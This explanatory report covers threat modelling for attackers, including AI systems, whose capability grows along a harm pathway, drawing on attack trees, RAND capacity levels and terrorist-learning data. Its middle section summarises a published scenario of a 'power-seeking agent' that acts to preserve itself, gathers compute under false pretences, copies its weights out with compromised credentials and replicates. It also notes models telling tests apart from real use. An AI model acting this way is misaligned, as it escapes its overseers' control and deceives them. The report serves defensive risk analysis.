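# Threat actors whose capability can grow partway through an AI harm pathway

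## What changes when the attacker can become more capable

A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about. It names a threat actor, meaning whoever or whatever carries out the harmful steps, and lays out a harm pathway, the sequence of steps from the actor's starting position to the harm. Security engineers have long used threat models to decide which defences a computer network needs. Companies that build advanced AI now use them to decide which abilities of a new system to test before release. Common pathways include AI products that help someone build a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks or automate AI research, according to Zhang (2026) in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*.

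Developers tie the results of these tests to capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or a halt. A threshold works as an if-then commitment. If a model's measured skill at offensive hacking, for example, crosses the threshold, safeguards that the developer wrote down in advance take effect. A threshold makes sense only in relation to some attacker, because an ability that adds nothing to a state intelligence service may be what a beginner lacked.

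Every threat model needs a starting profile of the actor's skill, resources and access before the first step. Analysts usually write this profile once and apply it to the whole pathway. That simplification is reasonable for most human attackers, but it is harder to justify for an AI system, which may gain computing power, write better tools, run more copies of itself or help train a stronger model before it reaches the step that causes the harm.

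### How analysts profile a human attacker

AI developers' safety policies vary a good deal in how they describe attackers. Zhang collected every such description in the published policies of twelve developers, as they stood in April 2026. Magic, a developer of coding models, gave the fullest description for cyberattacks, a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Microsoft wrote of a "low-skilled actor" and a "well-resourced and expert actor", while Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes another policy that separates state from non-state actors and high skill from low. As a remedy, Zhang proposes a standard form with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure,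 money and time horizon.

The best-known scale of attacker capability comes from the American research organisation RAND. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reduces funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access to five levels of "operational capacity" (OC), so that a company can state which attackers its defences should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same five levels to the know-how behind AI systems.

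| Level | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; only the insider has access |
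| OC4: standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

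RAND treats the levels as points on a continuum, and each level includes the capacities of those below it. Each accompanying score is an estimate of how likely a single operation at a given level is to succeed with a given method of attack, based on what is currently feasible.

For a short human attack, a fixed profile loses very little accuracy. Someone with a few days and $1,000 will not turn into a team of ten professionals before the operation ends. States do improve, but they do much of that work between operations. RAND points out that they develop attack methods in advance, maintain them and use them many times, so each additional attack costs far less than the original development. The starting profile already includes that investment. If a group comes back stronger the following year, the analyst can assign it to a higher level and repeat the assessment.

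Access is a partial exception. RAND's list of attack methods includes widening a foothold, where an intruder on one machine gains the privileges to reach others, so ordinary threat models do let an attacker's access grow during an operation. But they hold skill, staff and money constant. That assumption is already weaker at OC4 and OC5, where an operation runs for a year or more and people have time to learn.

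### What can grow when the actor is an AI system

Irregular's *Threat Models* (2024), a one-page matrix from an AI security company, lists actors from the non-technical person up to the nation state, along with what AI could add to each one's expertise and scale. The actor is a person or an organisation in every row except the last, where it is the AI model itself and the two entries are "AI model self-improvement" and "Autonomous Replication". The matrix doesn't give a size or speed for either, so an analyst who uses the last row has to supply both.

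To do that it helps to separate three things that people tend to run together when they speak of "the AI".

The first is the model's weights, the numerical parameters that encode what it learned in training. In a conventional deployment, they stay the same while the model runs. Changing them takes further training.

The software around a model's weights, and the amount of computing power and text the model can use, can all change while the weights stay the same. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. RAND estimates that three words make about four tokens. Inference compute is the computing power a trained model uses while it works on a task, and a token budget is the maximum amount of text it may read and write during one attempt. The scaffold is the software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Signals in the Noise*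 (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to detect runaway AI systems from publicly available information, describes the scaffold's parts: a layer that splits a goal into sub-tasks and decides which tool to use next, a working memory for the current session, a long-term store that persists between sessions, and connections to outside services.

The number of running copies of a model can also change, since one set of weights can run as a single agent or, with enough machines, as a thousand at once.

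A test before release fixes the model's weights, a scaffold chosen by the testers, and the budget or number of attempts, and the score applies to that combination. Zhang gives the example of whether a tester should count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred. The answer depends on how much time and money the attacker can keep spending. An actor that earns money along the pathway may be able to make only five attempts at a task at the start but a hundred by the end.

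Some developers try to test for attackers who are better equipped than their own staff. Zhang quotes Microsoft's rule that testers should extrapolate to the resources available to real actors, and OpenAI's aim of approximating the high end of what misusers could draw out of a model. As quoted, both concern what an attacker can bring to bear on the model, and neither covers how that would change in the middle of an attack. Meanwhile, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that capability improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including larger allowances of inference compute. It also finds that models more often distinguish test settings from real use, so even the starting profile may rest on a score that is too low.

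### Four routes, from hours to months

An AI actor could become more capable partway along a pathway by four routes:

- With more inference compute, the same weights work through more intermediate steps before they commit to an answer, and the gain arrives within minutes or hours.
- Through tools, memory and learning, the actor writes programs for its own use, keeps what it has found out and corrects its methods, over hours to days.
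- With money, machines and copies, the actor obtains funds or computers, lawfully or otherwise, and runs more instances of itself, over hours to weeks.
- Through a successor model, the actor helps to design, train or improve a later AI model, which may take weeks if it modifies an existing model and months if it starts afresh.

These are rough planning figures, and they will change as the technology does. The estimate for acquiring resources has the widest range. Bollinger and colleagues note that human campaigns take weeks or months and that an AI agent could acquire the same resources in hours. Their illustrative story still spans several weeks, because the agent is trying not to attract attention.

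A system can become more capable by the first three routes without any change to its model's weights. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from CRUX, a project that tests AI agents on real-world tasks, in which researchers asked an agent to develop an iPhone application and publish it in Apple's store. Partway through, the agent reorganised its own workflow unprompted and cut its running costs by a factor of ten. It was no cleverer afterwards, but it could do ten times as much work with each remaining dollar. A successor model, by contrast, has new weights that the original test never covered. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, concludes that a safe evaluation result cannot certify that a self-improving system is safe.

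A bootstrapping step is one whose success makes the actor more capable in later steps. Such steps can reinforce one another. For example, an actor who obtains money can buy inference compute, which makes the next tool easier to write.

### A single profile for an actor that grows

*Signals in the Noise* also contains a full profile of an AI system as a threat actor, which it describes as the first to apply a formal threat intelligence framework to a non-human actor. Bollinger and colleagues used the Diamond Model, a cybersecurity framework that describes an intruder under the headings adversary, capability, infrastructure and victim. Their "power-seeking agent" works inside an AI company's research systems and starts acting to preserve itself after an update to its reward function. Over several weeks, it obtains extra computing power through requests that look legitimate, uses compromised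 credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers, and starts more copies of itself there. By the time researchers try to isolate it, several copies are running elsewhere. It then pays for more computing power with cryptocurrency earned from bug bounties, the rewards companies offer for reports of security flaws.

The agent has more machines, copies and money at the end of the scenario than at the beginning. Yet Bollinger and colleagues' profile gives it a single level of technical sophistication, "frontier-level as of early 2026", which they illustrate with software tasks that take a human expert over four hours. They do state that capability scales with compute and that this creates a feedback loop. They also describe the agent's skill at evasion as variable and expect its origin to become harder to trace as it acquires its own infrastructure. But they don't assign a skill level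 to any stage or estimate how much capability a given amount of extra compute would add. The profile may be enough for a study of which traces to look for, though someone setting a capability threshold needs those numbers.

Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent could produce 5 million tokens of output a day, at a cost of about $75. At that price, the $1,000 budget of RAND's amateur pays for roughly thirteen days of one agent's work, and a crime syndicate's $1 million pays for about 13,000 agent-days, or some 150 agents for three months. These figures leave out the cost of the text the agents read, and a day of an agent's output is not equivalent to a day of a professional's. Even so, an actor that finds money could quickly move between rows of a table that treats staff and budget as fixed.

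It is unclear how realistic this scenario is. Bollinger and colleagues write that current agents cannot yet replicate fully autonomously with publicly available techniques, and that their profile assumes near-future improvements. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured a rise in self-replication capability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 but saw no spontaneous attempts. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rate the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies they found point in opposite directions. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, which they describe as a generation old. The ability seems to be growing, but there is little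 evidence that a system would use it unprompted. A threat model cannot rely too heavily on that lack of evidence, because a person could deliberately launch an agent with instructions to spread.

The analyst has to ask whether the actor can do things at step five that it could not do at step one. Suppose the power-seeking agent's first four steps are obtaining the extra computing power, the stolen copy of its weights, the outside instances and the bounty money, and the fifth is an attack on an electricity grid that the model failed to carry out in testing before release. An analyst using a fixed profile would mark step five as impossible and treat the pathway as closed. That conclusion could be wrong even if the test result was accurate, because all four earlier steps were bootstrapping steps.

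The analyst has to update the actor's profile at each step of the pathway, whether the pathway is drawn as a simple list or as an attack tree, a diagram that breaks the attacker's goal into sub-goals. Giving the actor its later strength from the outset, for instance by moving it up two of RAND's levels, overstates the chance that the agent survives its first steps and hides the stage at which detection would be easiest. At step one the agent still has to get past the company's monitoring with the skill it has that day, and Bollinger and colleagues expect that early attempts to gather resources may leave obvious traces. Every bootstrapping step therefore needs a growth term, an estimate of how much completing it raises the actor's capability.

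## How to represent an attacker whose capability changes

Analysts often draw a harm pathway as an attack tree, and the usual methods for calculating risk from an attack tree assume that the attacker's capability stays the same throughout. To represent growth, analysts can add capability to the model as a variable that increases when a step succeeds. This requires more guesses, though, and the usual methods are good enough for some pathways.

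### How an attack tree works

To draw an attack tree, an analyst puts the attacker's goal at the top, as the root, and divides it into sub-goals until reaching basic steps that aren't worth dividing further. Gates join the levels. An OR gate succeeds if at least one node beneath it does, and an AND gate succeeds only if all of them do. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer trace the idea to a 1991 diagram of how to gain administrator privileges on a Unix computer, and count more than 30 related methods since.

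*Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) defines an attack tree as T = (N, t, ch), where N is a finite set of nodes, t gives each node's type, and ch lists each node's children. The tree has one root and no cycles, and its basic steps are exactly the nodes without children. An attack is any set of basic steps. To check whether it succeeds, the analyst marks those steps as true and works up through the gates to the root.

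Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use the theft of a PIN code as a small example. The thief can either steal a notebook that contains the code, or intercept transactions and break their weak encryption. The root is therefore an OR gate, with the notebook theft on one side and an AND gate for interception and decryption on the other. They give the notebook theft a probability of 0.07, the interception 0.95 and the decryption 0.01.

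Calculations start at the basic steps and work upwards, with one arithmetical operation for each kind of gate. The table shows the calculations for the PIN theft. The probabilities are those just given, but the costs and skill levels are invented: $500 and level 2 for the notebook, $100 and level 1 for the interception, and $300 and level 4 for the decryption.

| Quantity | At an AND gate | At an OR gate | Result for the PIN theft |
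|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likeliest route | Multiply | Take the largest | 0.07, through the notebook |
| Probability that at least one route works if the thief tries both | Multiply | Multiply the chances of failure and subtract from 1 | 0.079 |
| Lowest cost | Add | Take the smallest | $400, through the encryption |
| Lowest skill that suffices | Take the largest | Take the smallest | Level 2, through the notebook |

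The method is quick, since it visits each node once, but it has two weaknesses that matter for an actor that grows.

Multiplying the success probabilities of an attacker's steps requires those probabilities to be independent. In *TRESPASS*, Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues give the example of an attacker who must crack a password and then exploit a vulnerability, each with a 0.2 chance of success. The chance of doing both is 0.04, but only if cracking the password doesn't change the chance of exploiting the vulnerability. In *Calculating Adversarial Risk from Attack Trees*, Pieters and Davarynejad similarly criticize existing methods for treating a step's cost and its probability of success as unconnected.

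The bottom-up method's other weakness is that it can count a step more than once when the step serves several branches. Suppose an attacker needs (a or b) and also (b or c), where a, b and c cost 3, 2 and 4. Doing b once satisfies both, so the cheapest attack costs 2, but the bottom-up method counts b twice and gets 4. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that with such shared steps the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. A bootstrapping step will often be a shared step, because extra computing power or a better tool can help on many branches at once.

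### What "dynamic" means in the literature

Despite their name, "dynamic" attack trees do not represent an attacker whose capability changes. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues call a tree dynamic if it contains a sequential AND gate, whose children must succeed from left to right. Each basic step still has one fixed value, whatever the attacker has done before. The definitions also vary between tools, and Konsta, Di Federico and colleagues (2024) note in *Attack Tree Generation via Process Mining* that there is no common agreement on what an attack tree means.

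*Time Dependent Analysis with Dynamic Counter Measure Trees* (Kumar, Guck and Stoelinga, 2015) models an attacker who benefits from having longer to try but doesn't improve with practice. The probability that the attacker has completed a step by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is a constant rate. A step with a 25% chance of success within ten hours has a 44% chance within twenty, but someone who has failed for nine hours has the same chance in the tenth hour as in the first. The tree also includes countermeasures, in which the defender detects an attack and then mitigates it.

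Defenders can also set an attacker back. *Reasoning about Moving Target Defense in Attack Modeling Formalisms* (Ballot, Malvone and colleagues, 2022) covers systems that keep changing their configuration, such as a server that moves to a new network address every 20 minutes, so that what an attacker learned while scouting the system goes out of date. A model of a growing actor also needs to allow for losses of capability, since an actor that has acquired computers can lose them.

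Two recent papers consider adaptive attackers, who make better use of the ability they already have. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (2026), the attacker has a limited number of attempts and decides whether to keep attacking part of a network or stop and accept an alternative payoff. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) gives every step a fixed probability of success and mentions a possible extension in which the attacker reallocates the budget after seeing which steps have worked.

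It is hard to prove that nobody has built an attack tree in which the attacker's skill changes. But when Kordy and colleagues compared the methods in their survey on thirteen aspects, including whether each could handle time, order and defences, they did not include whether the attacker's skill could change. *Timed automata as a formalism for expressing security* (2022), a later survey, compares translations of attack trees into automata, which are diagrams of states and the moves between them. The properties it lists for checking are again time, cost and probability.

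### Attack graphs and attacker profiles

Attack graphs come closer to representing a changing attacker because they record what the attacker has gained so far. Each step has preconditions, such as access to a particular machine, and completing it may satisfy the preconditions for other steps, so an intruder can build up privileges from a single foothold.

A Bayesian attack graph attaches a table to each vulnerability, giving the chance that the attacker exploits it for every combination of earlier successes and failures. The steps no longer have to be independent, so an analyst could write capability growth into the tables by hand. But the work increases quickly, because a step that depends on ten earlier ones needs a table with 1,024 rows.

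ADVISE, a security modelling method from the University of Illinois, comes closest to a full solution. In *Implementing the ADVISE Security Modeling Formalism in Möbius*, Ford, Keefe and colleagues describe its four kinds of state variable: access, knowledge, skill and goals. Access, knowledge and goals can change while the simulation runs. For example, an attacker who shuts down a web server achieves the goal of denying service and loses access to the server. Skill has a score from 0 to 1,000, but "as implemented, skill state variables are constant".

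An analyst can work around this restriction because ADVISE lets the formulas for a step's cost, duration and chance of success refer to the current state. For example, the analyst could add a knowledge variable called "has written a working exploit tool" and give later steps a higher chance of success whenever it is true. The actor would then perform better after writing the tool, even though its skill score stayed the same.

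Before each step, the simulated adversary in ADVISE looks a set number of steps ahead and chooses the most attractive option, given its preferences about cost, payoff and detection. If it looks only one step ahead, it has no reason to acquire computing power, because the payoff comes later. An analyst who sets this planning horizon too short will conclude that the actor wouldn't bootstrap.

*Quantitative Security Risk Modeling and Analysis with RisQFLan* (ter Beek, Legay and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool that separates the attack tree from the attacker. The tree defines which attacks are possible, and a probabilistic automaton describes how a particular attacker behaves. Each move in the automaton has a rate, and may also require a condition to hold or update a variable. RisQFLan turns the rates into probabilities by dividing each one by the total for the moves available at that point.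 In the paper's bank robbery example, a thief who has opened the vault has a rate of 2 for success and 1 for failure, so the chance of getting away with the money is two-thirds.

An attacker's profile can greatly affect the chance of success. Ter Beek and colleagues tested several attackers on the same attack tree for breaking into a wireless network, where trying steps in the wrong order could ruin the attack. An attacker who knew a correct order always succeeded. One who chose at random and couldn't undo a mistake succeeded slightly more than 60% of the time, and one who favoured the wrong order succeeded about 40% of the time.

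RisQFLan also lets the analyst give an attacker an initial advantage, such as one of the vault's codes. The analyst enters the rates as numbers beforehand, and only defences and detection scale them. To make the thief improve, the analyst could write two versions of the same move with different rates and use a variable to choose between them.

### Capability as a state variable

It is simpler to let capability vary directly. To do that, the analyst first has to separate the attacker's skill from the difficulty of each step, which Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues did for a different reason. They wanted to analyse one system against many attackers without re-estimating every probability, so they annotated the tree with difficulties and put the skill in an interchangeable profile. One of their formulas for combining the two is a logistic function. For an attacker with capability c and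 a step with difficulty d, the probability of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d)).

If the probability of success is p, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is capability minus difficulty, c − d. An attacker whose capability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Each extra unit of capability multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so one extra unit raises the chance to 73% and two raise it to 88%.

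The formula comes from item response theory, which psychologists use to score examinations whose questions differ in difficulty. Pieters, van der Ven and Probst, in *A Move in the Security Measurement Stalemate*, connected it with the Elo ratings of chess players and treated an attack as a contest between the attacker and a security control. *Quantitative penetration testing with item response theory* proposes estimating the formula's difficulty values from the results and working times of penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, while allowing for each tester's skill.

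Those profiles keep c constant during an attack. To represent growth, the analyst needs one more rule:

- At step i, the log-odds of success are c − d_i.
- After each success, c increases by g.

Here g is the growth term, which can differ from step to step and is zero for an ordinary step. If the actor loses a resource, c goes down. Because c includes everything from the past that affects the actor's chances, the model is still a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and the tools for analysing such chains still work.

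A small gain in skill (g) can change which route looks most dangerous. Pieters, Hadžiosmanović and colleagues worked through a tree for an attacker with skill 1. One route had two steps, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.62, so the chance of completing both was 0.31. Cracking a password had a probability of 0.38, which made it the most attractive option. If completing one of the two steps raised the attacker's skill by 1, the two-step route would have a probability of between 0.41 and 0.46, depending on the order of the steps, and would be more likely to succeed than cracking the password.

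Using a single number for capability is a big simplification. An agent that gets better at writing exploits may be no better at persuading an employee to hand over a password, and money may buy more attempts without making any one attempt more likely to work. An analyst can use several capability variables, or make the number of attempts depend on money, but each addition needs its own estimate.

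### A four-step example

In this invented example, an actor has to complete four steps in order, with difficulties of 0, 1, 2 and 3. It gets one attempt at each step, and a failure ends the attack. The actor's capability starts at 0 and, in the version with growth, increases by 1 after each success.

| Step | Difficulty | Chance with fixed capability | Capability with growth | Chance with growth |
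|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.047 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Whole pathway | | 0.00076 | | 0.0625 |

With fixed capability, the actor completes the pathway about once in 1,300 attempts. When its capability can grow, it succeeds once in 16 attempts, about 82 times as often. The actor's starting profile and the defences are the same in both cases.

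Multiplying is valid, because the chance of completing a sequence is always the product of the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones succeeded*. The error is using the chances that the actor had at the outset. An evaluator who tests a new model on step four, without any tools or resources from steps one to three, will correctly measure 0.047, but the right figure for an actor that reaches step four is 0.50.

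The opposite mistake is to give the actor its final capability of 3 from the beginning. This would put the probability of the whole pathway at 0.31, about five times too high. However much the actor's capability grows later, the pathway's probability cannot exceed 0.50, because the actor has to pass the first step with the capability it started with.

Early gains matter most, because they carry over to everything that follows:

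| Which gain the defender removes | Probability of the whole pathway | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0625 | |
| From step 1 | 0.0097 | 6.4 times |
| From step 2 | 0.018 | 3.5 times |
| From step 3 | 0.034 | 1.9 times |
| From step 4 | 0.0625 | None |

In general, a small increase in the gain from one step raises the logarithm of the total probability in proportion to the sum of the failure chances at all later steps. A gain therefore adds little when the later steps are already almost certain to succeed. In the example, the sums are 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, from the first step to the last.

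Making step 1 harder by one unit would cut its chance of success from 0.50 to 0.27 and reduce the total by a factor of 1.9. Removing the capability gained from step 1 would reduce the total by a factor of 6.4. If step 1 were the theft of computing power, for example, defenders might do more good by making access to stolen machines quick to revoke than by making the machines somewhat harder to steal.

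The order of the steps also matters when capability grows, whereas with fixed capability the probability of completing all four is the same in any order. An actor whose capability grows but who had to start with the hardest step and finish with the easiest would succeed with probability 0.0089, a seventh of the original figure. In this example, the actor does best by taking the easiest steps first, so wherever the pathway leaves the order open, an analyst should assume that a competent actor will do the same.

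Growth can also give an actor reason to take steps that its goal doesn't strictly require. Suppose the actor has a 0.047 chance of success if it attempts the step of difficulty 3 directly. If it first tries a detour with a 50% chance of raising its capability by 2, its overall chance rises to 0.13, even if failing the detour ends the attack. A standard attack tree would leave out the detour. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues define the meaning of a static tree by its minimal attacks, which contain no logically unnecessary steps. The bug bounties in Bollinger and colleagues' scenario are such a step, because an agent doesn't need bounty money to attack an electricity grid, although the money may help.

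Gaining capability along the way also lowers the skill an actor needs at the start. By the rule in the first table, a pathway needs as much skill as its hardest step, which is 3 here. Suppose an actor passes a step whenever its capability at least equals the step's difficulty. With a gain of 1 per success, an actor starting at 0 would pass all four steps. With a gain of 0.5, it would have to start at 1.5. This result matters most for capability thresholds, because a developer who requires safeguards at level 3 could be three levels too late.

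The factor of 82 depends heavily on the rule that a single failure ends the attack. If the actor can instead retry each step until it succeeds, it will eventually finish with or without growth, after an average of about 8 attempts with growth and 35 with fixed capability. If each failed attempt carries a 10% risk that the defender permanently shuts the actor down, the chance of completing the pathway is 14% with fixed capability and 68% with growth, so growth multiplies the risk by about 5. This figure is a better guide for an AI agent that can retry easily, while the factor of 82 is closer to the truth for an actor that must avoid being noticed. Ter Beek and colleagues found a similar pattern for three attackers whose capability didn't grow. All three could retry an attack on an internet routing protocol, and all eventually succeeded, differing only in how long they took.

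### When the static tree is enough

The case for the static tree is fairly strong. Anyone can check it by hand, and a colleague who disagrees with the answer can point to the number responsible. Adding capability as a state requires at least one more number for every bootstrapping step, and the answer can be so sensitive to these numbers that an analyst could get almost any result by choosing g.

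More data is also available for static trees, at least for human attackers. *How hard can it be?* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2024) derives fixed likelihoods from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of about 600 attack techniques observed in real campaigns, and generates a tree for every campaign in it. The likelihoods measure how often attackers choose a technique, but the catalogue doesn't show how often it works. Even so, no comparable catalogue exists for growth terms.

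The static tree gives nearly the right answer when the gains are small or the pathway is short. If the example had only its first two steps, a gain of 1 would raise the probability from 0.13 to 0.25, less than double. For the full four steps, the result moves with g as follows:

| Gain per success (g) | Effect on the odds at each later step | Probability of the whole pathway | Compared with no growth |
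|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.00076 | 1 |
| 0.1 | × 1.1 | 0.0013 | 1.7 times |
| 0.25 | × 1.3 | 0.0028 | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | × 1.6 | 0.0093 | 12 times |
| 1 | × 2.7 | 0.0625 | 82 times |
| 1.5 | × 4.5 | 0.19 | 245 times |
| 2 | × 7.4 | 0.31 | 403 times |

These multiples need to be compared with the other errors in the model. If the actor's starting capability were half a unit higher than the analyst thought, the static result would be about four times as large, and if it were half a unit lower, about a fifth as large. Few analysts are likely to know an attacker's skill more precisely than that. The effect of a gain of 0.25 or less is therefore within the static tree's existing uncertainty, and refining the tree to capture it would be wasted effort. The effect of a gain of 1 is far outside that range.

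Uncertainty about the actor's starting skill can also look like growth. Suppose there is no growth, but the actor's capability is equally likely to be 1 or −1. An analyst who averages the chances at each step and multiplies the averages gets a 0.0017 probability of passing every step. The true probability is 0.0059, because the actors who pass the first step are mostly the strong ones, who also do better later. So a run of successes may show only that the actor was stronger than expected from the start. To measure g, a tester has to compare the same actor with and without the resource or experience that the earlier step provides.

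To choose between the two models, an analyst can start by listing the steps that might raise the actor's capability, including optional detours. If there are none, the static tree is the right model. Otherwise, the analyst calculates the result with g at zero and again with the highest g that the evidence makes plausible, allowing retries if the actor would have them. If both results lead to the same decision, the static tree is enough, and the analyst records the second calculation as the reason for using it. If not, the analyst needs to model capability as a state variable.

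Suppose a developer requires stronger safeguards for any pathway with more than a 1% chance of success. In the four-step example, the total chance of success passes 1% when g is slightly above 0.5. The analyst then needs only enough evidence to tell whether g is above or below that point.

A before-and-after test can supply that evidence, because g is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the odds of success after the gain to the odds before it. If an agent solves 20% of a set of tasks without a tool it could have built at an earlier step, and 40% with it, the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.67 and g is about 1. On the invented pathway, a gain of that size at every step would change the decision.

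## What terrorist groups show about attackers that learn

Terrorist groups probably provide the best record of human attackers whose capability grows during a campaign. Most start small and attack repeatedly while a government tries to stop them, and researchers have logged the dates and death tolls of thousands of their attacks. As groups gained experience, they attacked much more often, but on average they didn't kill more people per attack. Researchers still disagree about why attacks became more frequent.

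### Attacks come faster with experience

In *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, Clauset and Gleditsch (2009) used a worldwide database of attacks from 1968 to 2008 and could link 10,335 of them to 910 groups. To compare the groups by experience instead of by date, they numbered each group's attacks in order and recorded the number of days between each attack and the next, counting several attacks on the same day as one.

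The median delay before the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. But groups that reached a twelfth attack took a median of 4.4 years to get there from their first. Eleven gaps of 124 days would total only 3.7 years, which suggests that a few very long pauses account for much of the time. The four most prolific groups (FARC in Colombia, the Taliban, the Basque group ETA, and Hamas) went from a median first delay of 433 days to a most recent delay of four days.

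Clauset and Gleditsch describe the pattern with a power law:

delay ≈ e^μ × k^(−β).

Here e^μ is the typical delay after the first attack, and β measures how strongly the delay depends on experience. If β is 0, experience makes no difference; if it is 0.5, the delay halves whenever experience quadruples; and if it is 1, the delay halves whenever experience doubles. Their estimate for all groups together was 1.0, with a standard error of 0.1.

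The medians they report fall more slowly than this estimate implies:

| Attack number | Observed median delay | Delay if β were 0.5, starting from 124 days | Median under the fitted model (β = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 124 days | 124 days | about 170 days |
| 12 | 35 days | 36 days | about 20 days |
| 25 | 21 days | 25 days | about 12 days |

Part of the difference arises because the database can't record delays shorter than a day, which flattens the curve for very active groups, but the last column already allows for this. An analyst who borrows the curve should therefore try values of β from 0.5 to 1 and see whether the decision changes.

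The database also covered mainly international attacks until 1997 and added domestic ones from 1998, so a group active in both periods could seem to speed up only because the database included more of its attacks. Clauset and Gleditsch therefore separately analysed the groups whose first attack came in 1998 or later. They found a β of 1.3, so the change in coverage alone does not explain the acceleration.

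### More members or better members

Clauset and Gleditsch attribute the acceleration mainly to labour. In their model, a group consists of small cells that plan attacks independently. Each attack brings publicity, which attracts recruits who form new cells. Suppose that a cell needs 120 days to prepare an attack and that each attack attracts enough recruits for one more cell. A single cell attacks after 120 days, two cells produce an attack every 60 days on average, and twelve cells produce one every 10 days. The group attacks more often although each cell still needs 120 days to prepare. The delay is 120/k days, which corresponds to a β of 1. When Clauset and Gleditsch simulated 10,000 such groups, they got the same exponent whether each attack brought many recruits or few.

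They conclude that learning played a smaller part. If members had also become more efficient, delays should have shrunk faster than recruitment alone could explain, and β would have exceeded 1. They also compared attack rates with expert estimates of group size. Among 80 groups that carried out at least two deadly attacks between 1998 and 2005, the larger ones had shorter delays.

This evidence does not settle the question, because the estimates gave only each group's maximum size, to the nearest power of ten. They can't show whether a group grew before it began attacking faster or afterwards. A group that learned to attack faster would also gain more publicity and more recruits, and would end up large. A β of 1 also doesn't rule out learning. In Clauset and Gleditsch's model, β is below 1 if a growing share of recruits goes into politics or social services, and learning could bring it back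 up to 1.

An analyst needs to know which explanation is right because a threat model treats the two kinds of growth differently. Extra members let a group make more attempts at once, while better members make each attempt quicker or more likely to succeed. In the logistic model of capability, only better members raise c.

### The progress curve and the defender's part in it

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, found a similar curve in Afghanistan and Iraq. For each province, they listed the "fatal days", on which insurgents killed at least one member of the coalition forces. They then fitted the intervals between fatal days to a progress curve, which engineers use to describe how production speeds up in factories:

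τ_n = τ_1 × n^(−b).

τ_1 is the first interval, τ_n is the n-th, and b determines how quickly the intervals shrink. Johnson and colleagues found that b was closely related to τ_1 across the Afghan provinces, with b = 0.91 × log10(τ_1) − 1.25.

Suppose the first two fatal days in a province are 100 days apart. The logarithm of 100 is 2, so b is 0.57. The tenth interval is 100 × 10^(−0.57), or about 27 days. The first ten intervals add up to about 460 days, compared with 1,000 if the pace had never changed.

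The relation between b and the first interval implies that the intervals in different provinces converge. If the first interval is 30 days, b is only 0.09 and the tenth interval is 24 days, close to the figure for the slower province. By about the thirteenth fatal day, the formula gives every province an interval of around 24 days. Some of this regularity may come from the fitting. When someone fits a line to scattered points, an error that raises its starting point also tends to make it steeper, so slow starts and fast acceleration would appear together to some extent anyway. But Johnson and colleagues predicted each province's later intervals from its first interval and the data for other provinces, and even their worst prediction had the right order of magnitude.

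Their explanation treats the conflict as a race. After each fatal day, the insurgents' lead over the military rises or falls as both sides adapt, and a larger lead means more frequent fatal days. If each rise or fall is like a coin toss, the lead's typical size after n steps grows with the square root of n, so b is 0.5. If the military never adapts, the lead grows at every step and b is 1, while if it matches every advance, b is close to 0. The measured values were scattered around 0.5. In Iraq, the intervals between fatal days grew longer again after the American troop surge, so an attacker's pace can also fall.

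On this account, b measures the attackers' progress *relative to the defenders*. An analyst who treats b as the attackers' own rate of growth, and then adds a separate term for detection and countermeasures, would count the defence twice.

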